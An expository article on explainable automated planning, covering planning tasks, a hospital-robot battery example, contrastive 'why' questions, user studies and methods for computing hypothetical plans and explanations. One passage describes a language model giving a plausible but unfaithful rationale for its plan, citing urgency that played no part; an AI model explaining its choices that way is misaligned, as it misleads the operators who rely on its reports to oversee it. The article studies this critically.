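# Explaining the plans of autonomous systems: rationales, counterfactual questions and what operators understand

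## What is a machine-made plan, and what counts as explaining it?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with computing courses of action. A program called a planner takes a description of a situation and a goal, and works out which actions, in which order, lead from one to the other. Engineers use planners in warehouses, energy grids, search-and-rescue work and space missions. In many of these settings, a person called the operator has to approve, change or supervise a plan they didn't make. Explainable planning is the study of how to give operators and others reasons for such plans. The field developed around planners whose inputs a person can read. Its questions now also apply to agents built on large language models, which can write both a plan and a justification for it in fluent prose.

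### Tasks, plans and policies

A planner works on a planning task, which describes the starting situation, the available actions, the goals and the limits. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write the task as a tuple M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at the pharmacy". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and I is the initial state. G is the set of facts that must be true at the end, whatever else is true. A is the set of actions, and C gives each action a cost.

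Each action comes with preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run. It also has add effects, which are the facts it makes true, and delete effects, the facts it makes false. An action a can run in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and running it produces the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Handing over a box of medicine, for instance, requires the box to be on board and the robot to be on the right ward. Afterwards "medicine delivered" is true and "medicine on board" is false. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less. Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which puts the general rules of a domain in one file and the objects,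 starting facts and goals of a particular problem in another.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) lists the strong assumptions behind this basic form: the planner has complete knowledge of the situation, nothing changes except through its own actions, and every action has exactly one outcome. Where outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence may fail at the first unexpected outcome, so the planner computes a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A hospital robot's policy might include "If the lift is out of order, take the ramp."

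The basic form also requires a plan to achieve every goal, but operators often want more than their resources allow. A soft goal is one that the operator would like to achieve but will give up if necessary. Each soft goal has a value, and the best plan achieves the highest total value without exceeding any limit.

### A hospital robot with too little battery

Suppose a hospital robot starts its round with 10 units of battery and has three deliveries to make, all of them soft goals. Delivering the medicine uses 4 units and has a value of 5. Delivering the samples uses 5 and has a value of 4, and delivering the linen uses 3 and has a value of 2. Each battery figure covers the whole trip, so the order of the deliveries does not affect the total.

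| Deliveries | Battery cost | Value | Within 10 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4 | 5 | yes |
| Samples | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Linen | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Medicine, linen | 7 | 7 | yes |
| Samples, linen | 8 | 6 | yes |
| Medicine, samples | 9 | 9 | yes |
| All three | 12 | 11 | no |

All three deliveries would use 12 units, two more than the battery holds. Of the combinations the battery can cover, medicine and samples have the highest total value, so the best plan is to deliver those two and leave the linen.

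The battery here limits how much the robot can do. Smith (2012) observed in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that most work on soft goals had dealt with an easier case, called net benefit, in which the planner subtracts the cost of the actions from the value of the goals. With the same numbers, a net-benefit planner would send the robot out with only the medicine, which gains a point (5 − 4), while the samples (4 − 5) and the linen (2 − 3) each lose one. Smith objected that energy and data storage do not convert into the value of a goal in this way. The difference also affects explanation, because a bigger battery would get the linen delivered if the robot had left it behind for lack of power, but not if delivering it was not worth the power.

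### The plan, the task and the search

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) points out that a plan gives the means of reaching a goal but not the reasons for choosing them. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and two pallets. In the optimal schedule, Tom drives to a shelf where a pallet is waiting, scans the shelf and leaves without the pallet, which Jerry fetches later. Tom's trip looks wasteful, but two rules in the planning task explain it. A robot can unload a pallet only onto a shelf that a robot has already scanned, and no robot can scan while carrying something. Tom therefore goes ahead to scan the shelves while Jerry carries the pallets. Someone who sees only the schedule can't work out those rules.

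*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) sorts the literature by whether a request for an explanation is about the plan itself, the planning task behind it, or the planner's search. For the hospital robot, an explanation of the plan might be that adding the linen would take the total to 12 units. An explanation of the task might cover who gave the medicine a value of 5, or why the task contains no action for recharging halfway. An explanation of the search might be that the planner went through every possible set of deliveries and discarded the one that broke the limit.

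Designers of planning algorithms and users of plans need different explanations, according to Chakraborti and colleagues. Designers want to see the search because it helps them debug. Users mostly want reasons drawn from the task, which hold whichever algorithm produced the plan. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) criticises offering users the search instead. Many planners choose actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal on a simplified version of the task. The paper argues that translating this into English as "because it got me closer to the goal" does not answer the user's question about why the planner chose an action.

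Sometimes, though, only the planner's search explains its choice. Nothing in the hospital task determines whether the medicine or the samples should go first, since both orders have a cost of 9 and a value of 9; the planner produced one of them. Similarly, a planner that stops once it can add nothing more to its plan might settle on medicine and linen, for a value of 7. No fact about the hospital would explain why the samples stay behind, because a better plan exists. Such planners are fairly common. Fox and colleagues noted in 2017 that, for tasks involving time and quantities, a number of planners could minimise total duration but almost none could optimise anything else.

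Questions also differ in scope. A local question concerns one decision ("why did the linen stay behind this morning?"), and a global question concerns the whole task or how the system generally makes decisions ("does the linen always come last?"). An operator who understands the task perfectly may still ask a local question, because working through a long plan by hand is tedious. What people ask can also change with experience. Krarup and colleagues report that when planners came into use for automated drilling, users began with global questions to check that the model was correct. Once they knew and trusted the model, they asked more about particular actions and the alternatives to them. Such questions often take the contrastive form "why A rather than B?".

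### From expert systems to explainable planning

People wanted programs to give reasons before explainable planning existed. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies if–then rules taken from specialists) that advised physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, its explanations began as a debugging aid. A RULE command printed the rule in use, at first in the programming language LISP and later in English so that physicians could read it. WHY and HOW commands followed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY and gets the rule that depends on the answer, types WHY again and gets the larger goal behind that rule, then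 types HOW to see what had established an earlier conclusion. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable program of this kind. But MYCIN's rules linked premises to conclusions without the medical knowledge of why the link held, which made them poor teaching material. Swartout's 1981 paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, argued that translating a program or its trace into English shows what the program did but cannot show why that was reasonable, because the programmer needs that knowledge only while writing the program and does not put it into the code. By 1990 Tong had listed three types of expert-system explanation in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, covering the inference on a particular case, the knowledge base and the control strategy. These types resemble the later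 division into plan, task and search.

As late as 2012, Smith, then at NASA, found the literature on explaining plans "surprisingly sparse". His example was the first year of the Mars Exploration Rovers, when a roomful of scientists and engineers met every Martian night to settle the next day's activities. The scientists wanted more measurements than time, energy and data storage allowed, and at first they did not know what was achievable or how much they valued one goal over another. Smith therefore proposed an iterative process in which people look at a draft plan, ask why it omits a goal or what would happen if an activity moved to 4 pm, add constraints, and have the planner try again. Five years later, Fox and colleagues drew up a roadmap for the field, motivated by trust, interaction and transparency. They listed six questions that users should be able to get answers to: why the planner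 chose an action, why it did not choose another, why its choice is better, why something cannot be done, why it has to replan now, and why it does not. They thought planners were better able than neural networks to answer these questions because planning tasks follow the AI researcher Drew McDermott's maxim of "axioms, not advice". A task describes what is possible in a hospital or on Mars but not how to choose, so a person who knows the place can read it without knowing how the planner works.

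### Computed reasons and written reasons

If the task is readable, a program can compute a reason, such as "The linen stays behind because 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the battery holds 10." Anyone who has the task can redo the sum. A language model can also write a reason, including for its own plan. Given the same figures in its instructions, it might propose the same two deliveries and add that the linen is not urgent today. The plan is right and the reason is plausible, but the task doesn't mention urgency, and the sentence alone is no evidence that urgency played any part in producing the plan.

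A rationale is a statement in ordinary language of why a planner or agent chose a plan or a step. It is faithful if it reports what actually determined the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues have a closely related requirement, soundness. A sound explanation gives the real reason for a decision, which implies that the decision will change if the stated conditions no longer hold. If a bank refuses a loan for lack of collateral, it should reverse its refusal when the applicant provides some. Likewise, the robot adds the linen to its round when its battery is raised to 12 units, so the battery was the real reason for leaving the linen out. If the language model is told that the linen has become urgent and still proposes medicine and samples, there is cause to doubt its rationale.

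Computed reasons have a weakness too, because they inherit every error in the task. Suppose the gauge is faulty and the battery holds only 8 units. The explanation that the round needs 9 units out of 10 still follows correctly from the task, but the robot stops in a corridor with the samples on board. Only someone who knows about the gauge can catch the error. This is one of many cases where the operator's understanding of the situation differs from the system's model of it.

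### What an explanation is supposed to achieve

MYCIN's builders eventually gave five reasons for wanting a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion fits poorly with the other four, since a good enough explanation can persuade people of a wrong conclusion. Explanations of plans have the same mixture of aims, so anyone judging whether they work needs separate names for five outcomes.

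Satisfaction is the operator's opinion that the explanation was good. Understanding is the ability to say correctly why the plan is as it is and what it would be under other conditions. For example, a nurse who understands the round can predict that two more units of battery would allow the linen to be delivered. Better decisions are choices that turn out better, whether the operator is picking between plans or revising the goals. Calibrated reliance means accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Effective oversight means that a person actually stops or corrects a bad plan before it causes harm, which takes time and authority as well as judgement.

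Any of these can improve without the others. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that users may be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they want to hear, and they advise against having a system learn which explanations make people happy. The nurse who reads that the linen is not urgent may be satisfied and never learn about the battery. A nurse who does learn about it may understand the plan better but have no use for that knowledge that morning, if the plan was already the best one and the hospital has no spare battery. A ward could also reject every plan that leaves less than 2 units in reserve. That rule would have stopped the round with the faulty gauge, even if nobody applying it understood why the planner preferred samples to linen.

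Better decisions and calibrated reliance are easier to confuse. If 9 plans in 10 are good, a supervisor who sees no explanations might reject the bad one and, out of caution, 2 of the good ones, which makes her right 8 times in 10. If explanations lead her to accept every plan, she is right 9 times in 10. She makes more correct decisions, but she now accepts the one plan she needed to stop. Oversight also depends on timing as well as good judgement, because even a supervisor who can tell every bad plan from every good one prevents nothing if the plans reach her after the robot has left.

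## What do people ask when they are shown a plan?

An explanation helps an operator only if it answers the question she had in mind, which may not be clear from her wording. Suppose a nurse sees the hospital robot's plan and asks, "Why isn't the linen going?" She may have expected the robot to take all three loads. If so, the answer is that the battery doesn't hold enough charge for all of them. But she may have expected the robot to take the linen instead of the samples. Battery charge doesn't explain that choice, since there is enough to deliver the medicine and the linen. The robot takes the samples because the task gives them a higher value than the linen.

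### The unspoken alternative

Researchers use the term "foil" for the alternative that a questioner has in mind. Krarup and colleagues illustrate its importance with a story from a 1982 book by Garfinkel. Someone asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all.

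*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It concludes that people ask why an event P happened instead of some other event Q, not simply why P happened. Such contrastive questions are in one way easier to answer because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990, they call only for a difference between the two cases rather than the full list of causes. That difference must be a cause of P with nothing corresponding to it in the history of not-Q. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) gives an example of an answer that fails this test. If someone expected Mr Jones to turn on the air conditioner and asks why he opened the window, "because he was hot" doesn't help, because the heat is a reason for doing either.

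Van Bouwel and Weber distinguished four kinds of explanatory question in 2002 and held that one of them, which asks for a general understanding of what things are like, has no foil. Miller's review concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so it supports the claim that all "why" questions have a foil better for questions such as "Why did the robot turn left here?" than for questions about how a system works in general.

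If the questioner leaves the foil out, the listener has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people do this, using 15 short scenes and 200 participants in four groups. In one scene, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group chose which of three possible foils the questioner had meant. The other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and expectations beforehand (0.58). For plans, this suggests that a guess at an operator's foil should start from the plan she has just seen, because seeing it changes which alternatives seem natural. However, the participants were told to assume that the questioner knew everything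 they knew, and an operator and a planner often have different information.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenes to four language models, none newer than 2025. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. A program that guesses the foil will therefore sometimes answer the wrong question, as Sutton did. It can avoid this by having the operator state the foil, if she has one.

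### 168 questions about three plans

Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people from outside the field of planning to find out which questions people ask about a plan. They described three scenarios in detail: a family of five had to cross a river under restrictions on sailing the boat, trucks and aeroplanes had to deliver six packages, and a robot had to place objects on a grid. Participants watched an animation of each plan, then watched it again and wrote down questions until they could think of no more. Of the 168 questions they produced, 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions.

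The team sorted 151 of the "why" questions into seven contrastive types. The examples in the table apply each type to the hospital robot.

| Type of question | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A used, rather than not used? | Why does it deliver the samples? | 75 |
| Why is A used in this state, rather than B? | Why does it take the ramp here and not the lift? | 35 |
| Why is A not used, rather than used? | Why doesn't it deliver the linen? | 17 |
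| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | Why does the medicine go first? | 10 |
| Why is A used outside a time window, rather than only within it? | Why does it deliver outside the morning shift? | 6 |
| Why is A used at this time, rather than at least some time earlier or later? | Why does it leave at 9:00 and not half an hour later? | 6 |
| Why is A not used within a time window, rather than used within it? | Why does it deliver nothing between noon and one? | 2 |

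The six remaining "why" questions were not about the plan. One participant, for example, asked why a pink square in the animation had turned green.

By this count 90% of the questions were contrastive, but many of the foils came from the sorting rules. When a participant named no alternative, the team took the foil to be that the action did not happen, so the 75 questions in the largest group can include a plain "Why did it do that?" Participants named another action they had expected only in the 35 questions in the second row. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Krarup and colleagues infer that users probably compare the plan with one of their own. The 35 questions support that inference well, and the other types less directly. The study does establish that these participants mostly asked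 about particular actions.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they limited questions about two of the three videos to decisions or actions in the plan. But the river video had no such restriction, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were "why" questions. The participants' knowledge of the rules was a more important influence. The team's hypothesis covered only cases where "the model is well known", and a person who knows the rules and has watched every step has few facts left to ask about. The participants were also observers, with no responsibility for the plan and no reason to change it.

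Some natural questions fall outside the seven types. Krarup and colleagues mention "Why did it take so long to accomplish A?" This question doesn't challenge any single action, and their system could not turn it directly into a restriction on the plan.

### When the rules are unfamiliar

People who are unsure of a task's rules ask about them, even after reading a description of the task. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) had members of the public plan package deliveries, a family's afternoon or the work of a Mars rover. Half of them could ask the system questions, and the researchers asked the other half which explanations they would have liked. Of the answers, 16% were about how the goals depended on one another and 14% were about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, whether a truck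 could go back the way it had come, or whether a child's guitar could stay at the music lesson. All the participants had read a description of the task before they started.

Krarup and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar pattern. In one, people learning to use an unfamiliar simulation tool mostly asked for definitions. In the other, people assessing a program that played the strategy game StarCraft asked "what" questions more than 70% of the time, largely to uncover hidden information about the game's present and past state.

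The largest collection of questions is about household robots. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos of robots doing chores, or written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Of the 1,893 usable questions, 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done and 12.6% were about what else it could do. Only 9.8% were "why" questions, and 28% of those stated a contrast.

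These results differ greatly from the 157 out of 168 in the planning study, but the two groups were missing different information. The viewers of the household robots saw clips averaging 35 seconds and did not know what the robot had been told to do or what it could do. The researchers also asked them for two questions about each scene and then two that went beyond it, which invited questions about the robot's other abilities. Neither percentage therefore measures how often people ask "why" in general. An operator who sees a whole schedule for a familiar ward is more like the participants in the planning study, while one who has just taken over a new robot is more like the viewers of the household robots.

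How often people ask a question is also a poor guide to how important they think it is. Wachowiak and colleagues had participants rate how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. Questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong, and how it made sure that its actions were correct, got the highest ratings, although they made up only 6.1% of the total. "Why" questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. Novices asked more about what had happened and the state of the house, while people who knew robots better asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions.

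### People who want to change the plan

An operator who can still change a plan may care more about what she can do with it than about why it looks the way it does. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) collected question types for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* by interviewing the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. When a plan existed but missed some goals, these users wanted to ask why it missed them, what would happen if they insisted on meeting one of them, whether that goal could be met, and how. When no plan existed, they wanted to know why, and how to make one possible. Such interviews can identify useful questions but cannot show how often each would come up at work.

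The wording of a question matters because it shows what the person is prepared to give up. In sample answers to "can I" questions, human planners never considered dropping a goal that the plan already achieved. By that convention, the answer to "Can I add the linen?" is no, because delivering all three loads would take more charge than the battery holds. The answer to "How can I get the linen delivered?" is to leave out either the medicine or the samples. The answer to "What if I insist on the linen?" is that the best remaining plan would deliver the medicine and linen, with a value of 7 instead of 9. The system can draw all these answers from the same facts about which goals conflict, but a nurse who wanted to know how to get the linen delivered and was told only "no" might give up on a plan that was available.

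In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that lay users often struggled to formulate questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions. The team therefore added a language model that suggested one to three questions at each step, which users could select with a click. In the main study, the group with this feature asked 1,679 questions, 61.7% of which were suggestions. A comparison group that chose questions from a fixed menu asked 22.8 on average, against 11.4 for the group with the language model, although one question to the language model could cover several goals.

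Suggestions help people to start, but they also influence what people ask. The group with suggestions relied heavily on "can" questions, and Fouilhé and colleagues think this may be because the program often proposed asking whether any other goals could be added. Designers can't tell what operators wanted to know from a record of their questions to such a system, because the questions partly reflect the program's suggestions. Studies can also hide the difficulty people have in asking questions. Both Fouilhé and colleagues and Eifler and colleagues excluded participants who had access to explanations and never asked for one. Their results on whether explanations help (see "Do explanations help people understand a plan and choose a better one?") therefore apply to people who managed to ask for one.

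### How people explain a difference between two plans

Researchers can also learn what people expect from an explanation by asking them to write one. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four tasks involving deliveries, a satellite, construction and a Mars rover. For each task, participants saw the best plan and then considered two added restrictions, such as having to use a different truck. Each restriction either made the plan slower or left no possible plan, and participants explained why, producing 160 explanations in total.

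The researchers wanted to know whether people use abstractions, which are simplified versions of a task with a condition or detail removed. In the delivery task, a refrigerated truck drives 10 minutes to a grocer and then 15 to a butcher. An unrefrigerated truck has to deliver the meat within 21 minutes, so it must drive 20 minutes straight to the butcher and then 15 to the grocer, which takes 10 minutes longer in total. Without the rule that meat spoils, both trucks could take the 25-minute route, so the rule is a cause of the delay.

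Two measures describe how well an abstraction explains a difference. Let C be the cost of the original plan and C′ the cost of the plan with the added restriction, and let C<sub>α</sub> and C′<sub>α</sub> be the same costs after the abstraction. Then

convergence = 1 − |C<sub>α</sub> − C′<sub>α</sub>| / |C − C′|

perturbation = |C − C<sub>α</sub>| / C.

Removing the spoilage rule closes the whole gap, so convergence is 1, and it leaves the refrigerated truck's plan unchanged, so perturbation is 0. An abstraction that cut the gap from 10 minutes to 4 would have a convergence of 0.6. High perturbation suggests that the abstraction has removed too much. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, a companion paper by Krarup, Coles and colleagues on automating such explanations, gives the example of a user who asks why a plan uses an electric truck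 and not a petrol one. The two plans would be equal if the petrol truck emitted no more than the electric one. They would also be equal if no driving were needed, but the user would learn very little from that explanation.

The researchers matched 151 of the 160 explanations (94%) to at least one abstraction. They classed 123 of the 160 as causal, meaning that the participant gave a reason for the difference, and the other 37 as descriptive, such as "more steps are involved". The explanations contained 265 abstractions, most of them about the conditions for an action (114) or its duration (101). Of the 265, 159 accounted for the whole difference, and 127 of those left the original plan's cost unchanged. Based on these results, the researchers recommend that automatic explanations account for the whole difference, change the original task as little as possible and draw on the task description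 as well as the plans.

They also recommend using as few abstractions as possible, but the evidence for that is weaker. They predicted that most explanations would give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 did, which was not a statistically significant majority. Another 43 combined two causes, and 37 combined three or more.

The 94% figure also needs careful interpretation, because an explanation could count as an abstraction even if the participant had not imagined the task without a rule. If someone wrote that the truck had no refrigeration, the coders recorded an abstraction of the refrigeration condition, and almost any sensible explanation of a delay will mention some condition or duration. The finding more firmly supports the claim that people pick out a few relevant features and ignore the rest of the task. This agrees with Miller's conclusion that people select one or two causes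 and rarely expect a complete account.

People also sometimes select the wrong features. Of the 265 abstractions, 48 did not reduce the gap. Many of these came from the satellite task, where participants attributed a delay to the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do both while doing something else, so neither added any time.

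## How can a system answer "why this rather than that"?

If a nurse asks why the hospital robot leaves the linen behind, a system can answer her directly by computing the best plan that includes the linen and showing its drawbacks. Krarup and colleagues built a system that does this for all seven types of contrastive question in their classification (see "What do people ask when they are shown a plan?").

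### From a question to a second plan

The operator chooses a question type from a menu and fills in the action to form a question such as "Why is *deliver linen* not used, rather than being used?" The system turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must include the linen delivery, and adds it to a copy of the planning task. The planner that made the original plan then solves the copy, and the result is called the hypothetical plan.

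Next, a separate program called VAL confirms that the hypothetical plan also works in the original task. The operator then sees both plans side by side with their costs. Colours mark the actions that are unchanged, new, removed or moved to a different time.

When the hospital robot has to take the linen, its best round carries medicine and linen. The system can tell the nurse that taking the linen would mean leaving the samples behind and would lower the value of the round from 9 to 7.

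Krarup and colleagues write Π for the original task, φ for the constraint and Π × φ for the restricted task. They require every plan for Π × φ to be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. The constraint can therefore remove plans but never add any, so the nurse can adopt the hypothetical plan if she prefers it. For the same reason, the hypothetical plan can never be better than the original if the planner always finds the best plan.

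In practice planners don't always find the best plan, and Krarup and colleagues distinguish four outcomes in the published version of their paper. If the hypothetical plan is worse, the explanation should show how the differences between the plans make it worse. If it is better, the system should acknowledge this and show where the improvement comes from. If each plan is better on a different objective, the explanation should describe both advantages. If the planner finds no plan, the system reports the failure and leaves the operator to interpret it.

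The operator can then ask another question about the original plan or any of the hypothetical ones. For example, if the nurse insists on both the linen and the samples, she gets a round worth 6, without the medicine. The exchange ends when she accepts one of the plans or rejects them all. Her constraints apply only to this exchange, so tomorrow's round will be planned from the original task.

### Forcing an action in and forbidding one

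The planning language PDDL can specify which facts must be true at the end of a plan, but it has no direct way to specify which actions the plan must contain. Krarup and colleagues therefore translate each requirement about actions into one about facts, a step known as compilation. An ordinary planner can then solve the restricted task without changes to its code.

To force an action *a* into the plan, the system invents a new fact, done<sub>a</sub>, which is false at the start. It replaces *a* with a copy, *a*′, that has the same preconditions and effects but also makes done<sub>a</sub> true. Finally, it adds done<sub>a</sub> to the goals. In the notation used earlier for planning tasks:

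F′ = F ∪ {done<sub>a</sub>}

add(a′) = add(a) ∪ {done<sub>a</sub>}

G′ = G ∪ {done<sub>a</sub>}

Only *a*′ can make done<sub>a</sub> true, so every valid plan must include it. In the nurse's question, *a* is the linen delivery, which was a soft goal but is compulsory in the compiled task.

To forbid an action, the system invents a fact that is true at the start and must still be true at the end, and has the action delete it:

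F′ = F ∪ {notdone<sub>a</sub>}

I′ = I ∪ {notdone<sub>a</sub>}

del(a′) = del(a) ∪ {notdone<sub>a</sub>}

G′ = G ∪ {notdone<sub>a</sub>}

Nothing can restore the fact once it is gone, so any plan that uses *a*′ fails to achieve a goal. The new fact is specific to one robot and one pair of places, so it blocks only that trip. Deleting the action from the task would block more, because PDDL describes actions in general terms, such as "robot *r* drives from *x* to *y*", and without that description no robot could drive anywhere.

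A "forbid" question can reveal the purpose of an action that looks pointless, as in an example with the warehouse robots Tom and Jerry. In the original plan, which takes 20 minutes, Tom scans the last shelf that needs it and then drives to another shelf where he has nothing to do. If the system forbids that trip, the best plan it finds takes 23.5 minutes. Only one robot fits at a shelf, so without the trip, Tom blocks Jerry and has to deliver the second pallet himself.

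The system handles questions about timing and order in a similar way. It confines an action to a time window by giving it a precondition that is true only during that window. It puts one action before another by making the later action depend on a fact that only the earlier one can make true.

To answer "Why A at this point, rather than B?", the system keeps the original plan up to that point, replaces A with B, and plans again from the resulting state. Suppose the operator asks why Tom scans a shelf instead of picking up the pallet that is waiting there. If Tom picked it up, both robots would be carrying pallets and no shelf would have been scanned. Neither robot could then scan a shelf, so neither could ever put its pallet down. The system would find no plan from that state, which explains why Tom scans the shelf instead.

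A hypothetical plan can satisfy the constraint without doing what the operator had in mind. When the operator asks why Tom doesn't scan shelf 4, the planner sends him to scan it and then continues as before, finishing three minutes later, but the scan serves no purpose. Krarup and colleagues therefore devised a stricter compilation, which marks every fact that depends on the requested action and requires at least one goal to be marked. The new plan takes 29 minutes. Tom now puts a pallet down on shelf 4, which requires the scan, and immediately picks it up again. The plan would still work if the scan and both pallet moves were removed. Ruling out such detours altogether would probably require a long further search, with a new plan for each group of unnecessary actions.

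### How long an answer takes

An operator may not wait for an answer that takes much longer to compute than the plan did. Krarup and colleagues tested how long answers take to compute, using 12 standard tasks about astronauts' schedules, lifts, and crates moved by trucks and hoists. For each task, they generated ten random questions of each of the seven types, which gave 840 restricted tasks. The planner had three minutes for each restricted task, or six minutes for those based on one especially hard task.

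Across the 12 tasks, the median change in planning time for each task ranged from a saving of 60 seconds to an increase of 3.7 seconds. Individual results varied much more, from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower. Constraints can save time by ruling out unpromising parts of the search.

These times cover only the search for a first plan, which may be a poor one. The planner used the rest of its time limit to look for improvements, so an operator who wants a good alternative may have to wait about as long as for the original plan.

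The medians also leave out 86 restricted tasks for which the planner found no plan in time. The "forbid" questions had the most failures, 30 out of 120. Twenty of those came from the two smallest astronaut tasks, where every "forbid" question failed. The plan for one of these tasks had only 12 actions, so the task may have been impossible without some of those actions, but the planner didn't prove this. An operator who is told that no plan was found can't tell whether her alternative is impossible or the planner needed more time.

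A second experiment tested what happens when questions accumulate. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers generated a random question about the latest hypothetical plan, added its constraint to the earlier ones and repeated this up to 12 times, with five minutes of planning time for each step. The planner could still solve 20 of the 30 tasks after all 12 questions. In three of the other ten, it managed only two or four questions, fewer than the average of about five that people asked in a trial of the full system (see "Do explanations help people understand a plan and choose a better one?"). A single awkward constraint usually seemed to cause the failure, rather than the gradual build-up of constraints.

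The two experiments show that the method is often fast enough for a conversation. However, both used random questions, and the second discarded any that provably had no answer, so the results do not indicate how often the method would fail on questions operators ask.

### When the alternative is a poor one

What the nurse wants to know is how much value she would have to give up to get the linen delivered. If V\* is the value of the best possible plan for a task, the true loss is

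V\*(Π) − V\*(Π × φ).

The system instead reports V(π) − V(π′), where π and π′ are the plans the planner found. The two figures are sure to match only if both plans are optimal for their tasks.

Suppose the planner stops as soon as it can add nothing more to its plan. When it has to include the linen, it might add the samples, after which the medicine no longer fits, and stop at a value of 6. The nurse would be told that including the linen lowers the plan's value by 3 points, when it only has to lower it by 2.

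The answer can even make the better choice look worse. If the planner had originally chosen medicine and linen, worth 7, the nurse might ask why the samples were left out. When required to include the samples, the same planner might again miss the best round and choose samples and linen, worth 6. The system would report that taking the samples lowers the value by 1, although the best round, worth 9, includes them.

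The experiments suggest that such errors are a practical concern. On the harder tasks, many of the random constraints led to better plans than the original. One of them shortened a plan of 256 time units by 85. A good question can therefore improve the plan even if it explains nothing. But if the planner is unreliable, a hypothetical plan that looks worse is weak evidence for the original.

One remedy is to keep looking for a better alternative before answering. Sarwar does this for hybrid systems, which combine on–off choices with quantities that change continuously, such as a car's speed. The system repeatedly rewrites the hypothetical task and reruns the planner to find an alternative competitive with the original on a measure such as duration. It searches by bisection, halving the range of possibilities at each step. For example, if the original plan takes 20 minutes and the first alternative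 takes 40, the next attempt might have a limit of 30. If the planner succeeds, the search continues between 20 and 30, and if it fails, between 30 and 40.

The same approach lets an operator question the duration of the whole plan, which the seven question types do not cover directly. However, a failure at 30 minutes may only mean that the planner stopped searching. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a planning task for a hybrid system has a solution. Sarwar therefore adds bounded reachability analysis, a mathematical check of whether the system can reach the goal within a set bound. This check can prove that no plan exists within that bound.

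### From consequence to cause

Even if two plans are perfect, an operator who compares them side by side may not see why one is better. Krarup and colleagues say in the published version of their paper that an explanation should cover which actions differ, how those differences affect the plan's quality, and how the actions in each plan depend on one another. Their display highlights only the differing actions, so the operator must work out the rest. The two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to her question, because the planner can rearrange anything the constraint does not fix.

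Suppose someone asks why a delivery company is using truck 1 and not truck 2. Comparing the two plans shows that truck 2 would take a longer route. The cause is that truck 2 is too heavy for a bridge, but the bridge's weight limit appears in neither plan. *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find such causes automatically, on the premise that "because you asked for truck 2" is not a helpful explanation. The program searches for an abstraction, such as removing the weight limit, that makes the best plans for the two trucks equally good.

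The method also applies to the linen. Without the battery limit, the robot makes all three deliveries whether or not the linen is compulsory. Both rounds are then worth 11, so the battery limit explains the whole gap between 9 and 7. But any change that frees two units of battery would also close the gap, such as cutting the medicine trip from 4 units to 2 or the linen trip from 3 to 1. The measures introduced earlier for such simplifications can't distinguish between these answers. Convergence is 1 for all of them, and perturbation is |9 − 11| / 9 ≈ 0.22, because the value of the original round rises from 9 to 11. The nurse would probably find "the battery is too small" the most natural answer, but the program would need some other way to select it.

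Finding a cause also takes much longer than finding a hypothetical plan, because the program has to solve two planning tasks for every set of details it tries. The domains in the 2026 follow-up by Krarup and colleagues had between 22 and 66 details that could be removed, and just 22 details can form more than four million different sets.

The follow-up reduces the search in several ways. The order in which details are removed makes no difference, so the program tries each combination only once. Removing details can never make the best plan worse, and the program uses this fact to decide when to stop pursuing a combination. Once a set of details explains the whole gap, the program doesn't need to try larger sets that contain it.

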